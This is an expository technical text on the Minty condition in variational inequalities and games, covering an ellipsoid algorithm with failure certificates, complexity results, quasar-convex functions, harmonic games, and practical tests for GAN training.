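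The ellipsoid algorithm also tolerates some violation of the Minty inequality. Anagnostides and colleagues allow ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ to fall to −ρ times the squared gap at z, for ρ up to 1/(72R²L). Since the gap is at most 2R‖F(z)‖, the violation can be at most ‖F(z)‖²/(18L), whereas extragradient with a short real step handles violations up to almost ‖F(z)‖²/(2L). The ratio game with ε = 0.49 shows the difference. After its square is rescaled to side 2, as the theorem requires, the relaxed condition holds only for ρ of at least 0.0023, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.0016. Soleymani and colleagues widen the admissible range.

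### A certificate that the condition fails

If the Minty condition fails, the ellipsoid may shrink below the volume limit without any center passing the test. The points visited then contain a proof of the failure. The proof is a strict expected solution, a distribution like those in the plateau section but with a margin:

E⟨F(z), z′ − z⟩ ≥ s for every feasible z′ and some s > 0.

Such a distribution cannot exist if there is a Minty solution z*, because ⟨F(z), z* − z⟩ ≤ 0 at every z, so the expectation for z′ = z* cannot be positive. Conversely, on a bounded, closed convex set, the minimax theorem implies that a strict expected solution exists whenever there is no Minty solution.

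The function f(x, y) = (x − y)² has no saddle point on the square [−1, 1]², and its operator is F(z) = 2(x − y)·(1, 1). If x = 0 and y is −1 or 1 with probability ½ each, then F(z) is (2, 2) or (−2, −2) and has mean zero. Therefore E⟨F(z), z′ − z⟩ = −E⟨F(z), z⟩ = 2 for every z′. A Minty solution z′ would make this expectation at most 0, so the game has no Minty solution.

Anagnostides and colleagues find the weights in general by using the trial points ã of the failed run. They show that every feasible z′ violates the Minty inequality at one of these points by an amount of order ε². Choosing the best weights for a fixed list of points is a convex problem of moderate size. The complete algorithm therefore returns, in polynomial time, either a point with gap at most ε or a certificate with s of order ε², whether or not the Minty condition holds.

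Finding an approximate Stampacchia solution is PPAD-complete in general, and deciding whether a strict expected solution exists is NP-complete. The algorithm avoids both difficulties because it is guaranteed only to return one of the two, not a particular one. On (x − y)², the Minty condition fails, but the first center, (0, 0), is stationary, so the algorithm stops there without detecting the failure. A run that ends with a Stampacchia solution is therefore not evidence that the Minty condition holds.

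*Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) introduced expected solutions without the strictness as a relaxation and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding them with general operators. In games, they correspond to coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint play such that no player gains by committing beforehand to a fixed strategy. The correspondence is loose because the expected inequality bounds only the sum of the players' gains.

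For two players with concave payoffs, Anagnostides and colleagues strengthen the result to cover each player separately. Their algorithm finds either an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium in which any fixed deviation by a player lowers that player's payoff by at least an amount of order ε⁶. An algorithm for three players would have to solve general two-player games, because adding a third player whose payoff is always zero rules out every strict equilibrium of this kind.

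The learning rule optimistic mirror descent has a similar guarantee but is slower. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria* what happens when both players use it with a constant step size. Within a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, either play comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium at some round, or the average distribution of play is a strict coarse correlated equilibrium.

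### How hard the check is

Deciding whether a problem satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a strict expected solution, which can always be built from a number of points polynomial in d.

The hardness proof of Anagnostides and colleagues uses a game in which the second player's payoff is always zero. Only the first player contributes to the Minty inequality, so the condition holds exactly when the first player has a dominant strategy, one that is best against everything the opponent can do. The first player can take a safe payoff v or play a strategy x and receive g(x, y), where g is bilinear. One extra action of the second player makes every other choice worse for the first player than the safe one, so no other strategy can be dominant. The safe choice is dominant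 if and only if g never exceeds v. Deciding whether a bilinear function on a cube exceeds a given value is NP-complete, because such functions can encode satisfiability problems. The proof still works when a constant error is allowed.

This game has concave payoffs but is not zero-sum. A zero-sum game with concave payoffs is convex-concave and satisfies the Minty condition whenever its feasible set is bounded and closed. The hardness therefore needs a separate argument for minimax problems, and minimization alone is enough. A symmetric matrix A is copositive if uᵀAu ≥ 0 for every vector u with nonnegative entries. Testing this is coNP-complete, and Anagnostides and colleagues use it to show that checking a single candidate point is already hard. For existence, let a be the largest absolute value among the entries of A, and minimize

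f(u, v) = uᵀAu + vᵀAv + 2a(Σu_i)(Σv_i), with all entries of u and v in [0, 1].

If A is copositive, then ⟨∇f(z), z⟩ = 2f(z) ≥ 0 on the whole cube, so the origin is a Minty solution. If A is not copositive, f is negative somewhere. Suppose a Minty solution (u*, v*) still existed. Swapping u and v leaves f unchanged, so (v*, u*) would also be a Minty solution. The set of Minty solutions is convex, so it would contain their midpoint (w, w). Every Minty solution of a minimization problem is a global minimizer, so f(w, w) would be negative. But f(w, w) = 2wᵀAw + 2a(Σw_i)² is never negative, so no Minty solution exists. Testing the Minty condition exactly is therefore coNP-hard, even for quadratic minimization over a cube.

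The condition is easy to check when a game is given as a full table of payoffs. A linear program can find the distribution over action combinations that minimizes the players' total gain from deviating, and the Minty condition holds if and only if this minimum is zero. The program has one variable per action combination, so a two-player game with 100 actions per player needs 10,000 variables, while a 50-player game with two actions per player needs 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

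Some games that are easy to solve fail the check. Suppose two players each choose one of two actions, and each receives 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If a fair coin decides which action both play, each player gets 1. A player who instead committed to a fixed strategy would get only ½, so the two players' total gain from deviating is −1 and no Minty solution exists. Yet players who take turns choosing the best reply would agree after one move.

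### The Minty solution itself is out of reach

The fast algorithm finds a Stampacchia solution, which need not be a saddle point. Finding the Minty solution is much harder, even when one is guaranteed to exist. In the plateau section's one-dimensional example, a flat interval with a dip of width 2ε, any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε gradient evaluations to locate the dip.

In high dimension, Anagnostides and colleagues hide a bowl at one corner c of the cube [−1, 1]^d:

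f(x) = −(max(1 − ‖x − c‖², 0))².

The corner is the global minimizer and a Minty solution. The gradient is zero at x unless every coordinate of x has the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of c. If c is chosen at random, an algorithm needs on the order of 2^d queries to find the bowl, even though the required accuracy, L and the bound on F are constants. Every point with zero gradient is an exact Stampacchia solution, so the ellipsoid algorithm returns the center of the cube after one test.

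### Structures that guarantee the condition

Since a general test is out of the question, users have to prove the condition from the structure of a problem. One such structure also excludes misleading flat regions. A function f with minimizer x* is quasar-convex if, for some λ between 0 and 1,

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ λ(f(x) − f(x*)) for all x.

The right side is never negative, so x* is a Minty solution. A point with gap ε also has a function value within ε/λ of the minimum. The case λ = 1 is star-convexity. The nonconvex function x²/(1 + x²) satisfies the inequality on [−3, 3] with λ = 0.2, but no positive λ works on the whole line.

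For these functions the ellipsoid method can skip the trial step. At any center whose value is more than ε above the minimum, the plain cut already keeps x* inside the retained half-space by a margin proportional to λε. Anagnostides and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for global minimization that does not require a continuous gradient. Because the minimum value is unknown, the algorithm does not test whether a center is a solution. It returns the center with the lowest value found.

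Harmonic games satisfy the condition after a change of weights. Candogan and co-authors proved that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, in which the players' interests are aligned, and a harmonic game, in which they conflict. In *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024), Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that plain follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often in every harmonic game. Follow-the-regularized-leader converges to an equilibrium when it uses the look-ahead described earlier.

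A lopsided version of matching pennies shows how weighting the players' payoffs can make the Minty condition hold. Let s and t in [−1, 1] describe how strongly each player leans towards heads, and let the payoffs be st and −2st. Then F = (−t, 2s), and the only equilibrium is s = t = 0. The Minty product relative to this equilibrium is −st + 2st = st, which is negative at (1, −1), so the condition fails. Halving the second player's payoff leaves both players' incentives unchanged and makes the product zero everywhere, so the condition holds.

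The weights of a large harmonic game are not known in advance, so Anagnostides and colleagues treat them as unknowns. If player i has weight w_i and strategy x_i, the new variables are w_i and the product w_i·x_i. The new operator G satisfies ⟨G(z), z⟩ = 0, and −⟨G(z), z′⟩ is the sum of the players' gains from deviating to the strategies in z′, weighted by the weights in z′. This sum doesn't depend on the weights in the current point z, so only the candidate solution z′ has to contain the right weights. For lopsided pennies that candidate is s = t = 0 with weights ⅔ and ⅓.

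The resulting Lipschitz constant L can be exponentially large, because recovering x_i means dividing by a weight that may be tiny. Extragradient would therefore need exponentially small steps. The ellipsoid algorithm's running time depends on L only through log L, and it yields the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate Nash equilibria in harmonic games with many players, provided that expected payoffs can be computed efficiently.

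### What a practitioner can do

For a neural network, the condition is an assumption about structure that no experiment can confirm. Experiments can refute it, at least locally, and the certificate extends the test on saved GAN weights proposed earlier. Let z_1, …, z_k be the saved weights, with F computed on a large batch at each of them. For any weights p_t that are nonnegative and sum to 1, no Minty solution lies within distance r of a chosen point c if

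Σ p_t⟨F(z_t), c − z_t⟩ > r‖Σ p_t F(z_t)‖.

This is the certificate above, applied to a ball around c. With a single saved point and c equal to the final weights, it reduces to the earlier test, except that a negative product also rules out every point within some distance of the final weights. Averaging several saved points can enlarge the ruled-out ball, because their gradients partly cancel. In the (x − y)² example they cancel completely, and two points rule out the entire plane. Passing the test does not prove that the condition holds, because a different choice of p_t and saved points might reveal a violation.

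The ellipsoid algorithm is unsuitable for training networks. For a network with a million weights, its d × d matrix has 10¹² entries and its iteration bound is on the order of 10¹⁴. Extragradient's iteration bound does not depend on d. Noise is also a problem for the ellipsoid algorithm, because a single bad gradient can produce a cut that permanently discards z*, whereas extragradient can recover from a bad step.

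Players also could not follow the algorithm independently as a learning rule, because each cut combines the gradients of all players and a central computer chooses the next center. The centers need not converge; they move around the feasible set until one passes the test, and that center is the output. The algorithm suits problems with few variables and high accuracy requirements, such as computing an equilibrium of a moderately sized game to ten digits.
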